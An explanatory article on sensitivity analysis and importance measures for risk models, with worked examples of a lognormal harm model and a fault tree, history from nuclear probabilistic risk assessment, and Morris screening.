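# Sensitivity Analysis and Importance Measures: Finding Which Assumptions Drive a Risk Estimate

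## What it means for an assumption to drive a risk estimate

Sensitivity analysis is the study of how the result of a calculation depends on what goes into it. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017) adopts a definition in which the analyst divides the uncertainty in a model's result among its sources. Importance measures are related scores that engineers use to rank the parts of a system, such as the pumps, valves and human operators of a nuclear plant, by how much they affect the risk of an accident. Both serve people who want to know which of the many assumptions behind a risk estimate are responsible for its value.

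A risk model calculates an estimate of risk from assumptions about events, probabilities and harms. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced the task to three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Anything the analyst feeds into the calculation is an input. A few inputs are undisputed counts, but most are estimates, and an uncertain input has a range or a probability distribution instead of a single value. Saltelli, in *Sensitivity Analysis for Importance Assessment*, also allows a switch between rival formulas to count as an input, so that the analysis covers the model's structure as well as its numbers. The output is the quantity that the model computes and the analysis examines, such as expected annual harm or the probability of a catastrophe. Saltelli advises choosing a narrow output, preferably a single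 quantity, that answers the question people want the model to answer.

### Example one: a product of four uncertain inputs

To estimate the harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, combine four factors: how many actors carry out a given kind of attack, how often each one tries in a year, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success does. Example one has the same shape, with invented figures:

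annual harm = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success

| Quantity | Median | Standard deviation of the natural logarithm | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 100 | 0.5 | 44 to 228 |
| Attempts per actor per year | 10 | 0.5 | 4.4 to 22.8 |
| Chance of success | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0% to 3.9% |
| Damage per success | $1 million | 1.5 | $85,000 to $11.8 million |
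| Annual harm (output) | $20 million | 1.71 | $1.2 million to $331 million |

Each input has a lognormal distribution, so its natural logarithm follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. This suits positive quantities known only to within a factor, because the true value is as likely to be more than twice the median as less than half of it. The distribution has no upper limit, whereas a probability does, but the chance of success would have to be almost ten standard deviations above its median to exceed 100%. The inputs are also independent, so knowing one gives no information about the others.

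Analysts usually combine these four distributions into a distribution for the harm by Monte Carlo sampling. A computer draws one value at random from each input's distribution, multiplies the four together and records the result. One draw might be 130 actors, 8 attempts each, a 1.5% chance of success and $3 million of damage, which comes to $46.8 million. After tens of thousands of repetitions, the recorded results approximate the distribution of the output, and the analyst can read off its median, mean and percentiles. Murray and colleagues do this with expert judgments. Each expert supplies a most likely value and a confidence interval, the analysts fit distributions to them, and the simulation carries the experts' uncertainty through to the total. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* points out that this step should ideally come before any sensitivity analysis, because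 analysts have to estimate an uncertainty before they can apportion it among the inputs.

Example one is simple enough to check by hand. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and a sum of independent normal quantities is normal, so the harm is lognormal. Its median is 100 × 10 × 0.02 × $1 million, or $20 million. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, adds up across independent terms, so the logarithm of harm has a variance of 0.5² + 0.5² + 0.4² + 1.5² = 2.91 and a standard deviation of √2.91, or about 1.71. The 5th and 95th percentiles lie 1.645 standard deviations either side of the median on the logarithmic scale, at about $1.2 million and $331 million. The mean is $20 million × e^(2.91/2), or about $86 million. It is more than four times the median because a few very large results pull it up, and about four in five draws fall below it.

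### Example two: a fault tree with three failures

A fault tree is a logical diagram of the combinations of failures that cause an unwanted event, called the top event. In example two, the top event is harm, which occurs if safeguards A and B both fail or if device C fails. The failures are independent, with probabilities of 10% for A, 5% for B and 0.1% for C.

These three failures are the basic events of the tree, which the analyst does not break down any further. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, the analyst stops where the available failure data run out. A minimal cut set is a smallest combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event. Example two has two: A together with B, and C alone. In the glossary's illustration, a reactor loses outside power, its emergency diesel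 generators and its electric cooling pumps. The minimal cut set contains only the loss of outside power and the loss of the generators, because the pumps could not run without the generators anyway.

A and B fail together with probability 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. Adding 0.001 for C gives 0.006, but this double-counts the cases in which all three fail. Subtracting 0.005 × 0.001 leaves 0.005995, or about 6 in 1,000.

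The two examples come from different traditions. Fault trees belong to reliability engineering, and *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) traces them to Bell Labs, which devised them in 1962 for the US ballistic missile programme. Nuclear engineers adopted them, and in 1967 the British expert F. R. Farmer proposed judging reactors by the probabilities and consequences of a whole range of accidents. Norman Rasmussen of MIT then led the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, also known as WASH-1400, the first probabilistic risk assessment of its kind. The other tradition is statistical. *An annotated timeline of sensitivity analysis* (Tarantola, Ferretti and colleagues, 2024) follows it from Ronald Fisher's work on experimental design in the 1920s and 1930s to the computer models of the 1980s, when cheaper computing let researchers run random samples of inputs through complicated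 programs. In 1993 the Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol' published the variance shares now called Sobol indices. The two traditions have never been wholly separate, since some of the early software for sensitivity analysis came out of work on nuclear waste.

### Why a headline number is little use alone

In its 1975 press release on the Reactor Safety Study, the NRC put the chance that a person living near a nuclear plant would die in a reactor accident at one in five billion per year. Three years later, a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis reported that it could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but that the study had greatly understated their error bounds. The study had little data and no good way to quantify common-cause failures, in which a single fault disables several safeguards at once. (Example two ignores the same possibility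 when it multiplies 0.1 by 0.05.) In January 1979, the NRC's chairman sent Congress a policy statement (Hendrie, 1979) in which the commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and said it no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable.

The commission still allowed staff to use the same techniques to estimate the relative importance of accident sequences, provided the sequences were similar enough that missing data did not distort the comparison. The accident at Three Mile Island happened two months later. According to the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short account by the agency's historian, WASH-1400 had identified small losses of coolant and operator error as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown, and both occurred there. One accident cannot validate a ranking, and poor data can make a ranking wrong too. But an error that multiplies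 the estimated risk of every sequence by the same factor does not change their relative importance, so relative estimates can be accurate even when the absolute ones are not.

Even a sound headline number leaves out much about a risk. Kaplan and Garrick disliked the formula "risk is probability times consequence" because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance, and they held that a single number is "not a big enough concept" for risk. In example one, the mean of $86 million a year comes from a distribution in which most results are much smaller and a few are far larger. A steady annual loss of $86 million would have the same mean.

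Reporting a range helps only if the reader knows what went into it. Saltelli cites a sardonic principle from Andrew Stirling, who studies risk assessment, that the precision of outputs goes up as the accuracy of inputs goes down. An analyst can always get a tight answer by arbitrarily narrowing the inputs. Suppose someone enters the damage in example one as exactly $1 million. The 5th to 95th percentile range narrows to about $5 million to $76 million, and the mean drops from $86 million to about $28 million, although nobody has learned anything about damage. A reader who sees only the narrower range can't tell that it came from an arbitrary input. The economist Edward Leamer, whom Saltelli also quotes, proposed that a conclusion is sturdy only if the analyst has tried a wide enough set of assumptions to be credible and the resulting range of answers is still narrow enough to be useful.

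### Four meanings of "which input matters most?"

Saltelli observes that experts can rank the same inputs differently when nobody has specified the objective of the ranking. "Importance", like "risk", has several definitions. At least four are worth distinguishing for a risk estimate, because people with different jobs use different ones.

Factor prioritisation helps someone with a research budget decide which input to study further ("factor" is the statisticians' word for an input). Saltelli defines the most important input for this purpose as the one that would reduce the variance of the output most if the analyst learned its true value. Since nobody knows the true value in advance, the analyst compares the average reduction over all the values each input might take. In example one, the 95th percentile of harm is about 274 times the 5th. Learning the damage per success would cut that ratio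 to about 14, whatever the damage turned out to be, while learning the chance of success would cut it only to about 234. The definition assumes that every input costs the same to study. If loss data are unobtainable and attack counts are cheap, the money may be better spent on the counts.

Factor fixing means finding which of a model's many inputs can safely be held at one value. *A model and sensitivity analysis of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016), a paper on software testing, sets the demanding standard that fixing an input anywhere in its range should not significantly change the outcome. The chance of success in example one looks like a candidate, because holding it at 2% lowers the 95th percentile of harm only from $331 million to about $306 million. But holding it at 3.9%, the top of its range in the table, nearly doubles the median harm. The input therefore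 adds little to the spread of the estimate but can still shift its level, and whether it is safe to fix depends on which of these the user cares about.

For both purposes, the size of the scores matters as well as their order. *A Comparison for Non-Specialists of Workflow Steps and Similarity of Factor Rankings* (2025) gives an example of three inputs with scores of 0.29, 0.69 and 0.02. The input with a score of 0.69 is worth collecting more data on, and the one with 0.02 can probably be held constant. If each score were about a third, the inputs could still be ranked, but the ranking would give no good reason to favour or drop any of them.

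A plant operator must instead decide which safeguard deserves protection, a problem that need not involve uncertainty. In example two the three probabilities are exact, so there is nothing left to study, but the operator still has to decide where to send the maintenance crew. The joint failure of A and B accounts for about five sixths of the probability of harm, which is a reason to improve one of those two. But if B is out of service the probability of harm rises to about 10%, and if C is out of service harm is certain, which is a reason to guard C. Component importance measures quantify both the risk that better performance would remove and a component's significance for keeping risk at its present level, a distinction the NRC glossary also draws.

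Finally, a decision-maker wants to know what would reverse the decision. Under the glossary's definition, an assumption is "key" when it could affect the results behind a decision and so influence the decision itself. Which assumptions qualify depends on the decision threshold. Suppose a regulator will require a costly control if mean annual harm in example one exceeds $80 million. The mean is $86 million, so a 7% cut in the median of any one of the four inputs reverses the decision, and all four are equally critical. If the threshold were $10 million, the median of one input would have to fall by about 88%, and only the damage is uncertain enough to make that plausible. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) lists a closely related aim, factor mapping, which is finding the inputs most responsible for outputs in a particular region, such as above a threshold.

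The input that reverses a decision may be a choice rather than a measurable quantity. Saltelli describes an analysis of whether to burn solid urban waste or dispose of it. The uncertainty about the decision came from the choice of environmental index and not from the quality of the data, so more precise measurements of emissions, for example, would not have settled it.

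## Choosing the question: what contributes to risk and what contributes to uncertainty

Maintenance decisions call for risk importance, meaning how much a component or input contributes to the level of risk. Research decisions call for uncertainty importance, meaning how much uncertainty about an input contributes to the uncertainty of the estimate. An input can score high on one measure and low on the other.

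Example two shows this once its probabilities are no longer exact. Suppose long testing has narrowed the failure probability of A to between 9% and 11%, while B stays at exactly 5%. Hardly anyone has tested device C, so its probability has a median of 0.1% and a 5th to 95th percentile range of 0.01% to 1%. At the central values, the joint failure of A and B still accounts for about five sixths of the probability of harm, so A matters more to the risk than C does. But C matters more to the uncertainty, because moving C across its range takes the probability of harm from 0.51% to 1.5%, while moving A across its range only takes it from 0.55% to 0.65%.

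C's wide range also makes the risk ranking less certain. If C's probability is lognormal, there is about a one in eight chance that C contributes more to the risk than A and B do together. *Epistemic Uncertainty in the Ranking and Categorization of Probabilistic Safety Assessment Model Elements* (2008) proposes calculating such a probability for every pair of components in a nuclear risk model, so that decision-makers know how far to trust a ranking. (Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the value of a probability, as opposed to the randomness of the event itself.)

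### Equal effects, unequal uncertainties

Local sensitivity is the change in the output for a small change in one input around a chosen starting point, or in mathematical terms a partial derivative. At the medians of example one, an extra actor adds $200,000 to annual harm, an extra attempt per actor adds $2 million, and an extra percentage point on the chance of success adds $10 million. Ranking these figures would be meaningless, because the units differ. Analysts get round this with elasticity, the percentage change in the output for a 1% change in the input:

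elasticity of harm with respect to x = (x ÷ harm) × (∂harm ÷ ∂x)

Harm is the product of four factors, so its elasticity with respect to each is exactly 1. A 10% rise in any factor raises harm by 10%, and local sensitivity analysis ranks all four equally. But their contributions to uncertainty, measured by the variances of their logarithms, differ greatly.

| Input | Rise in harm from a 10% rise in the input | Variance of the logarithm | Share of the variance of log harm |
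|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 10% | 0.25 | 9% |
| Attempts per actor | 10% | 0.25 | 9% |
| Chance of success | 10% | 0.16 | 5% |
| Damage per success | 10% | 2.25 | 77% |

Each share is the input's variance divided by the total, 2.91. In models that are not simple products, an input's contribution to the variance of the log output is roughly (elasticity × standard deviation of the input's logarithm)², as long as the uncertainties are small and independent. An input's uncertainty importance therefore depends on both how strongly the output responds to it and how uncertain its value is. If investigators knew there were exactly 100 actors, the number of actors would explain none of the variance, but arresting half of them would still halve the harm.

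The elasticities are the better guide to where to put safeguards. Halving the attempts per actor cuts mean harm from $86 million to $43 million, and so does halving the damage per success. The choice between them depends on the cost and feasibility of each. Damage's 77% share has no bearing on that choice, because the range for damage describes what analysts don't know about it, and defenders may be able to change very little of it. The 77% is the relevant figure for deciding where to put research, at least if the inputs are equally hard to study. Andsten and Vaurio (1992), in *Sensitivity, Uncertainty, and Importance Analysis of a Risk Assessment*, made a similar division for a nuclear plant. They applied a risk assessment to decisions about safety improvements, training, permitted repair times and test intervals, and used a measure of uncertainty importance to find areas that needed development.

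Even a local ranking depends on what counts as an equal change. *Epistemic Uncertainty in the Ranking and Categorization of Probabilistic Safety Assessment Model Elements* uses the differential importance measure, which is the fraction of a small total change in risk that comes from one input. If every probability in example two rises by the same percentage, A and B tie for first, as they do under Fussell–Vesely importance, the fraction of the risk that involves a given component's failure. If every probability rises by the same absolute amount, C comes first, with about ten times the effect of B and twenty times that of A.

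### How nuclear analysts came to measure uncertainty importance

Measures of uncertainty importance for fault trees date from the 1980s. *A measure of uncertainty importance for components in fault trees* (Bier, 1983) is an MIT doctoral thesis on one such measure. *Sensitivity analysis approach for robust probabilistic risk assessment* (Ahmed, 1986) ranked components with respect to both the mean and the variance. Later analysts took up the version in *A Matrix-Based Approach to Uncertainty and Sensitivity Analysis for Fault Trees* (Iman, 1987), which is the average reduction in variance used in factor prioritisation.

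Iman and Hora (1990) observed in *A Robust Measure of Uncertainty Importance* that some events contribute both to the frequency of the top event and to the uncertainty about that frequency. They compared three measures of the contribution to uncertainty: the expected reduction in the variance of the frequency, the expected reduction in the variance of its logarithm, and a measure based on shifts in the quantiles of its distribution. They found that each had advantages and disadvantages.

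In example one, the variance of harm in dollars depends heavily on a few enormous draws, so two simulations of the same model can give quite different estimates of it. The variance of log harm is much more stable, but few decision-makers think in logarithms. A shift in a quantile is easy to explain. Holding the number of actors at its median lowers the 95th percentile of harm from $331 million to $293 million, while holding damage at its median lowers it to $76 million. But the shift depends on which quantile the analyst picks, and holding any of the inputs at its median doesn't change the median of harm.

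Iman and Hora's paper came out the same year as the final version of NUREG-1150, the NRC's study of severe accident risks at five US nuclear plants. Researchers later applied variance-based measures of uncertainty importance to the NUREG-1150 analyses in the 1990s.

### The output and its scale

The analyst has to choose an output before computing anything, and a different output can reverse the ranking. In example two with its uncertain probabilities, C dominated the uncertainty about the present risk. If the operator wants to take safeguard B out of service for repairs, the relevant output becomes the increase in the probability of harm while B is out, which is about 9.5 percentage points. Varying C across its whole range changes that increase only from 9.4 to 9.5 points, because C can fail whether or not B is working. Varying A across its much narrower range changes it from 8.5 to 10.4,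 so A dominates the uncertainty about the increase.

Zhu (2004), in *Criteria for Assessing the Quality of Nuclear Probabilistic Risk Assessments*, found a similar contrast in a reactor's cooling water system. The proposal was to allow a pump to be out of service for 100 hours instead of 25. Zhu scored each event by the percentage error that leaving it out of the model would cause, both in the baseline risk and in the change in risk. Two common-cause failures, each disabling a pair of pumps, scored relatively low on the standard importance measures, so an analyst who used those measures to decide which events to leave out would have omitted them. But a model without them greatly underestimated how much the proposal would increase the frequency of core damage.

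In example one, suppose the output is the mean. Raising the median of any input by 10% raises the mean by 10%, so the four inputs tie again. But raising the standard deviation of the logarithm of damage by 10% raises the mean by 27%. The same change to actors or attempts raises the mean by less than 3%, and the same change to the chance of success raises it by less than 2%. Uncertainty about damage therefore increases the expected harm as well as the spread.

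If the output is instead the probability that harm exceeds a limit, the effect of holding an input at its median depends on the limit. The probability that harm exceeds $100 million is about 17%. Holding damage at its median cuts this to about 2%, while holding any other input at its median leaves it at 16% or 17%. If the limit is $5 million, holding damage at its median raises the probability from 79% to 96%. If the limit is $20 million, the median of harm, the probability stays at 50% whichever input the analyst holds at its median.

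The choice between harm and log harm can change which input ranks first. If we add to example one a 1% chance that attackers obtain a tool that multiplies the whole year's harm by 100, the new input has a variance of 0.21 on the log scale. This is less than the variance of the number of actors, because the multiplier is almost always 1. On the dollar scale, the new input becomes the most important and by itself explains nearly three times as much variance as damage does. An insurer worried about insolvency would care about the dollar scale, but the log scale is better for someone who wants to know whether typical harm is nearer $2 million or $200 million.

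### Ranges, groups and a reactor model

Borgonovo, Apostolakis and colleagues (2003), in *Comparison of Importance Measures and Global Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in PSA*, applied both kinds of ranking to one nuclear model. (PSA, probabilistic safety assessment, is another name for probabilistic risk assessment.) They asked whether the elements that importance measures rank as important to the risk also contribute most to the model's uncertainty. The model covers a large loss of coolant at the Advanced Test Reactor, a research reactor in Idaho. Its output is the frequency of core damage from this accident. This depends on the frequency of the initiating leak and on 44 basic events, which combine into 239 minimal cut sets. *A Methodology for Determining Interactions in Probabilistic Safety Assessment Models* (2009) reuses the model and describes it in detail.

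Some of these events share a source of data. For example, the ventilation systems of three pumps have the same estimated failure probability, 1.4%. If that estimate is too low for one of them, it is too low for all three, even though the failures may happen independently. Borgonovo and colleagues call this epistemic dependence. An analyst who ignores it can seriously understate the uncertainty. If two safeguards share one uncertain estimate of failure probability, treating it as two independent estimates halves the calculated variance of the logarithm of their joint failure probability.

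Borgonovo and colleagues therefore concluded that analysts must study uncertainty at the level of the parameters, the separate quantities that had to be estimated. The reactor model has 31 of them. Standard software calculated importance for basic events, so a direct comparison needed measures that also work for parameters. The team used the differential and Fussell–Vesely measures, and also made an indirect comparison based on the scores of basic events.

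Every input in the study had a lognormal distribution with an error factor of 10, so its 95th percentile was 100 times its 5th. When all inputs have the same relative spread, the approximate formula above ranks them by elasticity alone, which gives the same order as the risk ranking for proportional changes. At the parameter level, the uncertainty ranking can then differ from the risk ranking only because the ranges are too wide for the approximation to hold. Agreement between the two rankings is therefore weak evidence that the same inputs would drive both risk and uncertainty in a model whose inputs had different relative spreads.

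The later study shows how much the ranking of inputs depends on the starting point when ranges are this wide. It first set every input to its 5th percentile and raised them to the 95th one at a time, then set every input to its 95th percentile and lowered them one at a time. The frequency of the initiating leak ranked first both times, but faults in level control fell from second to ninth, and having pump 4 out of service for testing or maintenance rose from 13th to second. Across all basic events, the correlation between the two rankings, with extra weight on the top ranks, was −0.03, so they were essentially unrelated. A pump's absence matters much more when its backups often fail than when they almost never do.

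Grouping also changed the order. Measured from the high end, the three ventilation failures ranked third, fifth and sixth as separate events, but second, behind the leak frequency, when treated as one shared parameter.

In the reactor model, the shared data determined how to group the inputs, but analysts often have some choice. Suppose an analyst working on example one multiplies actors by attempts to form a single input, total attempts, and splits damage into five independent, equally uncertain factors. Total attempts now explains 17% of the variance of log harm and each damage factor explains 15%, so total attempts ranks first, even though neither the world nor the total uncertainty has changed. A ranking is hard to interpret unless the inputs correspond to things that someone could study or control separately.

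### Does a wide range buy a high rank?

One objection to uncertainty importance is that an expert can move an input up the ranking by stating a wider range. Suppose the expert on attackers in example one replaces the range of 44 to 228 actors with 5 to 2,000 and leaves the median at 100. The actors' share of the variance of log harm rises from 9% to 55%, and damage drops to 38%, even though there is no new evidence and every elasticity is still 1. If research money follows the ranking, experts have a reason to overstate their uncertainty about their own subject. Overconfidence moves an input down the ranking. If the damage expert gives a value of exactly $1 million, with no range, damage contributes none of the variance, and actors and attempts lead with 38% each.

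A wide range should attract research money when it reflects real ignorance. The calculation takes the ranges as given, so the time to challenge an inflated range is when the expert proposes it. A good precaution is to ask every expert for the same percentiles and the evidence behind them, then calculate how wide a disputed range would have to be to change the ranking of the inputs. This is better than giving every input the same relative width, as in the reactor model, which would remove the incentive to exaggerate but also discard the information about how well each input is known.

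In example one, the number of actors overtakes damage only if its 5th to 95th percentile range is wider than about 8 to 1,180. A reviewer can use that result without settling the exact range, by asking whether any evidence suggests that the number of actors could plausibly be below 8 or above 1,180. This works for quantities on which there is some data, such as attack counts. If an input has no relevant data, the reviewer has to rely on the expert's range, and the objection still largely holds.

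## Varying one input at a time and screening many inputs

The most common form of sensitivity analysis is the one-at-a-time test. The analyst sets every input to a central value, moves one of them to a low value and then to a high value, notes the output each time, and puts the input back before moving the next. A model with k inputs takes 2k + 1 runs, so example one takes nine. With medians as the central values and the 5th and 95th percentiles as the low and high ones, the results are:

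| Input moved | Harm at its 5th percentile | Harm at its 95th percentile | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage per success | $1.7 million | $236 million | $234 million |
| Actors | $8.8 million | $45.5 million | $37 million |
| Attempts per actor | $8.8 million | $45.5 million | $37 million |
| Chance of success | $10.4 million | $38.6 million | $28 million |

A tornado chart shows these results as horizontal bars extending to either side of a line at the central estimate, here $20 million. The longest bar goes at the top, so the outline narrows towards the bottom like a tornado. The bar for damage is more than six times as long as the next one.

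On a logarithmic axis, the squares of the bar lengths are in the proportions 77 : 9 : 9 : 5, which are the shares of the variance of log harm from the previous section. For this model and this scale, nine runs are enough to find what drives the uncertainty, because log harm is a sum of four separate terms and the effect of changing one input doesn't depend on the values of the others.

*Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* gives several reasons why varying one input at a time is popular. If only one input has moved, it must have caused any change in the output. The method also keeps the other inputs at their central values, which modellers tend to trust and near which models are less likely to crash. A less respectable reason is that moving all the inputs together may produce an inconveniently wide range of results. Modellers have also used the method on estimates of AI catastrophe.

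### What the test misses

The inputs of example one interact on the dollar scale. Raising the number of actors from its median to its 95th percentile adds $2.2 million to annual harm if damage is at its 5th percentile, $25.5 million if damage is at its median, and about $301 million if damage is at its 95th percentile. The tornado chart shows only the $25.5 million increase. With every input at its 95th percentile, the model gives harm of about $2.4 billion, while adding up the four right-hand bars would suggest about $305 million. That combination is very unlikely, but about 7% of Monte Carlo draws exceed $236 million, where the longest bar ends.

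The test can also miss an input completely. In example two, suppose the analyst starts with everything working and lets one part fail at a time. Neither A's failure nor B's causes harm on its own, so only C gets a bar on the chart, although A and B together account for most of the risk. In *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (2016), an article for the Barcelona research news site UABDivulga, Saltelli gives the example of a chemical reaction that may become explosive only at particular combinations of the inputs, which a one-at-a-time test does not cover.

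Saltelli and Annoni made a more general, geometric argument against the test in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010). If every input is rescaled so that its range has length 1, the possible combinations of three inputs fill a cube, with the central values at its centre. Moving one input to the end of its range leads to the middle of a face, half a unit from the centre. So every point in the test lies within the largest ball that fits inside the cube, and that ball fills about 52% of the cube. The ball's share falls to 31% with four inputs and 0.25% with ten, so a one-at-a-time test of ten inputs leaves more than 99.75% of the space unexplored. If the analyst rescales independent inputs by percentile, these volumes are also probabilities, so about 69% of the Monte Carlo draws in example one fall outside the ball.

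A one-at-a-time test ignores most combinations of input values, but its ranking can still be right, as it is for log harm. Any practical sample also leaves most of a ten-dimensional space empty. However, the test can't reveal whether inputs interact, because detecting an interaction requires runs in which two or more inputs change. An analyst who relies on the test needs another reason to believe that the inputs don't interact, such as the model's formula. Few published analyses go further than this test. According to Saltelli's article, about 96% failed to vary the inputs together in 2014.

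### Morris's method

In 1991 the statistician Max Morris proposed a remedy that still moves one input at a time. *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments* describes plans made up of many small one-at-a-time tests, each with its own random starting point. The usual procedure, which Saltelli, Ratto and colleagues (2008), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis. The Primer*, set out in detail, is as follows:

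1. Divide the range of each input into a few levels, usually four. If an input is not equally likely to fall anywhere in its range, space the levels by percentile. A distribution with no upper limit has no 100th percentile, so the analyst cuts off the tails and might use the 5th, 35th, 65th and 95th percentiles.
2. Choose a random point on the resulting grid and run the model.
3. Choose an input at random, move it up or down by a fixed step and run the model again. With four levels the step is normally two thirds of the range, which makes all four levels equally likely to come up.
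4. Leave that input where it is and move another. Continue until every input has moved once. This path through the grid is a trajectory.
5. Calculate an elementary effect for each step: the output at the input's higher value, minus the output at its lower value, divided by the size of the step.
6. Repeat from new random starting points. Then calculate the mean of each input's elementary effects (μ), the mean of their absolute values (μ*) and their standard deviation (σ).

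The step in the fifth instruction must be expressed as a fraction of the input's range, not in dollars or attacks. Saltelli and colleagues show why with an output that is the sum of two inputs, one between 0 and 1 and the other between 0 and 10. Dividing by the step in the original units gives both inputs an effect of 1, although the second moves the output ten times as far across its range.

A product of two inputs is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose harm is the number of attacks (10, 20, 30 or 40) times the damage per attack ($1, $2, $3 or $4 million). Two trajectories might go like this:

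| Run | Attacks | Damage per attack | Harm | Elementary effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | $2 million | $20 million | |
| 2 | 30 | $2 million | $60 million | Attacks: 40 ÷ ⅔ = $60 million |
| 3 | 30 | $4 million | $120 million | Damage: 60 ÷ ⅔ = $90 million |
| 4 (new start) | 40 | $3 million | $120 million | |
| 5 | 40 | $1 million | $40 million | Damage: 80 ÷ ⅔ = $120 million |
| 6 | 20 | $1 million | $20 million | Attacks: 20 ÷ ⅔ = $30 million |

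Attacks and damage are equally important. Over the whole grid, the effects of each input are $30, $60, $90 and $120 million equally often, with a mean of $75 million. Two trajectories are too few to show this. They give a mean effect of $45 million for attacks and $105 million for damage, which makes damage look more than twice as important, because the second trajectory happened to move attacks when damage was at its lowest level and damage when attacks were at their highest.

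A trajectory through k inputs takes k + 1 runs, so r trajectories take r(k + 1). With 33 inputs, 20 trajectories take 680 runs. Calculating each effect from its own pair of runs would take 1,320, and estimating Sobol indices usually takes thousands.

### Reading the plot

The analyst usually plots each input as a point, with μ* on the horizontal axis and σ on the vertical. An input near the origin has little effect anywhere on the grid and is a candidate for fixing. An input far to the right with a low σ has a strong effect that is much the same whatever values the other inputs take. If σ is also high, the effect varies from one starting point to another. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) points out that the method cannot distinguish variation caused by an interaction from variation caused by a curve in the input's own effect. In the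 example above, attacks and damage don't interact on the log scale, but σ is still above zero because going from 10 attacks to 30 triples the harm, while going from 20 to 40 doubles it.

Morris's original plot had μ on the horizontal axis, and μ can be close to zero for an important input. Suppose the first input is the number of organisations that adopt a new security tool (again 10 to 40) and the second is the tool's net effect on each adopter's losses, with levels of −$3, −$1, $1 and $3 million. The elementary effects of adoption are then −$90, −$30, $30 and $90 million. Their mean, μ, is zero because adoption lowers losses in some runs as much as it raises them in others, but their mean absolute value is $60 million.

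Morris advised looking at μ and σ together, since an input whose effects cancel still has a high σ. But comparing two measures for each input is awkward when a model has dozens of inputs and several outputs. In *An effective screening design for sensitivity analysis of large models*, Campolongo, Cariboni and Saltelli (2007) proposed μ*, a single measure that ranks inputs reliably by itself. In a six-input test function that Saltelli and colleagues work through, the second most important input has effects of −1.24, 1.22, −1.14 and 1.14. Its μ is −0.004 and its μ* is 1.19. μ is still worth reporting alongside μ*, since it needs no extra runs. If the two are equal, the input always moves the output in the same direction.

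On a grid from the 5th to the 95th percentile, the true scores for example one are:

| Input | μ* | σ |
|---|---|---|
| Damage per success | $306 million | $468 million |
| Actors | $158 million | $315 million |
| Attempts per actor | $158 million | $315 million |
| Chance of success | $130 million | $269 million |

The order is the same as in the tornado chart, but damage now scores only about twice as high as actors, down from six times. Morris's method varies actors at every level of damage, including the highest, where each extra actor does the most harm. The high values of σ are a sign of interactions that the tornado chart didn't show. On the log scale, each input's effect is the same everywhere on this grid, so every σ is zero and a single trajectory of five runs gives the exact scores.

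### Screening a model with 350 inputs

*Near-Term Emission Targets Need Immediate Attention in the USA* (2026) applies the method to a much larger model. The model covers the US energy system rather than accidents or attacks, but the team used it to answer a similar question, how likely the country is to miss its target of cutting emissions to 50–52% below 2005 levels by 2030. They concluded that the target is probably out of reach. The team identified about 350 uncertain parameters and combined related ones into groups, such as the capital costs of residential and commercial gas furnaces. They screened the groups with Morris's method, rescaling the effects so that different units would not distort the ranking. They then split the most influential groups back into individual parameters and ran a Monte Carlo analysis on those.

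Total emissions depended most, by a wide margin, on methane's global warming potential, the number of tonnes of carbon dioxide that would warm the planet as much as one tonne of methane. The leakage rates of the natural gas system came next. The warming potential is 27 to 30 over a century but 81 to 83 over twenty years, so much of its uncertainty comes from the choice of time horizon, and better measurements would not remove it. Regulators can, however, both measure and reduce leakage.

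Earlier studies of energy models found that demand, fuel costs, discount rates and technology costs mattered most, but this one instead identified import and export prices, methane and policy requirements. The team attributes the difference to the outputs they chose and to their short time frame, because technology costs are much less uncertain over five years than over thirty.

### When screening is enough

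Screening is enough when the aim is to shorten a list of inputs and a clear gap separates the high scores from the low ones. Campolongo and colleagues tested this on a chemical model of a sulphur gas that marine plankton emit. The model had 56 inputs and each run took one to five minutes, so the 570 runs needed for ten trajectories took between ten hours and two days. The team then split the inputs into two groups, the 14 lowest-ranked and the other 42, and measured how much of the variance each group explained. The 14 inputs together explained less than 1% of the variance of each of the five outputs, so a modeller could safely hold them constant if variance was the only concern.

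A check of this kind is good practice after any screening. A version that takes less computation is to fix the high-scoring inputs, vary all the discarded ones together, and see whether the output changes much. Screening can't support a statement such as "damage explains 77% of the variance", because the scores are average changes in the output and don't add up to any total.

### How screening goes wrong

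Analysts typically use between 10 and 50 trajectories, and Saltelli and colleagues report good results with ten trajectories and four levels. Whether that is enough depends on σ, because the standard error of μ is σ divided by the square root of the number of trajectories. In example one, μ and μ* are the same, so the formula applies to both. With 20 trajectories, the standard error is about $105 million for damage and $70 million for actors. The true scores are $306 million and $158 million, so an unlucky sample could put actors first. A standard error nearly as large as the gap between two scores is a sign that their ranking may be wrong. Analysts can also check the ranking by running a second set of trajectories from new random starting points and comparing the results.

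Several refinements deal with sampling error. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) describes a variant that adds runs for inputs that look unimportant, to reduce the chance of discarding an important one. *An Efficient Morris Method-Based Framework for Simulation Factor Screening* describes a method that controls the false discovery rate, the expected proportion of inputs labeled important that are not.

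Random trajectories may bunch together, so other refinements improve their coverage of the grid. Campolongo and colleagues generate 500 to 1,000 candidate trajectories and run the model only on the ten or so that are furthest apart. Yu and Joseph (2026), in *Space-Filling One-Factor-At-A-Time Designs*, object that this selection pushes the points towards the edges and leaves large parts of the interior unexplored. They propose designs that spread the points more evenly while still changing one input at a time. Analysts can also use the same runs to fit a fast statistical approximation of the model.

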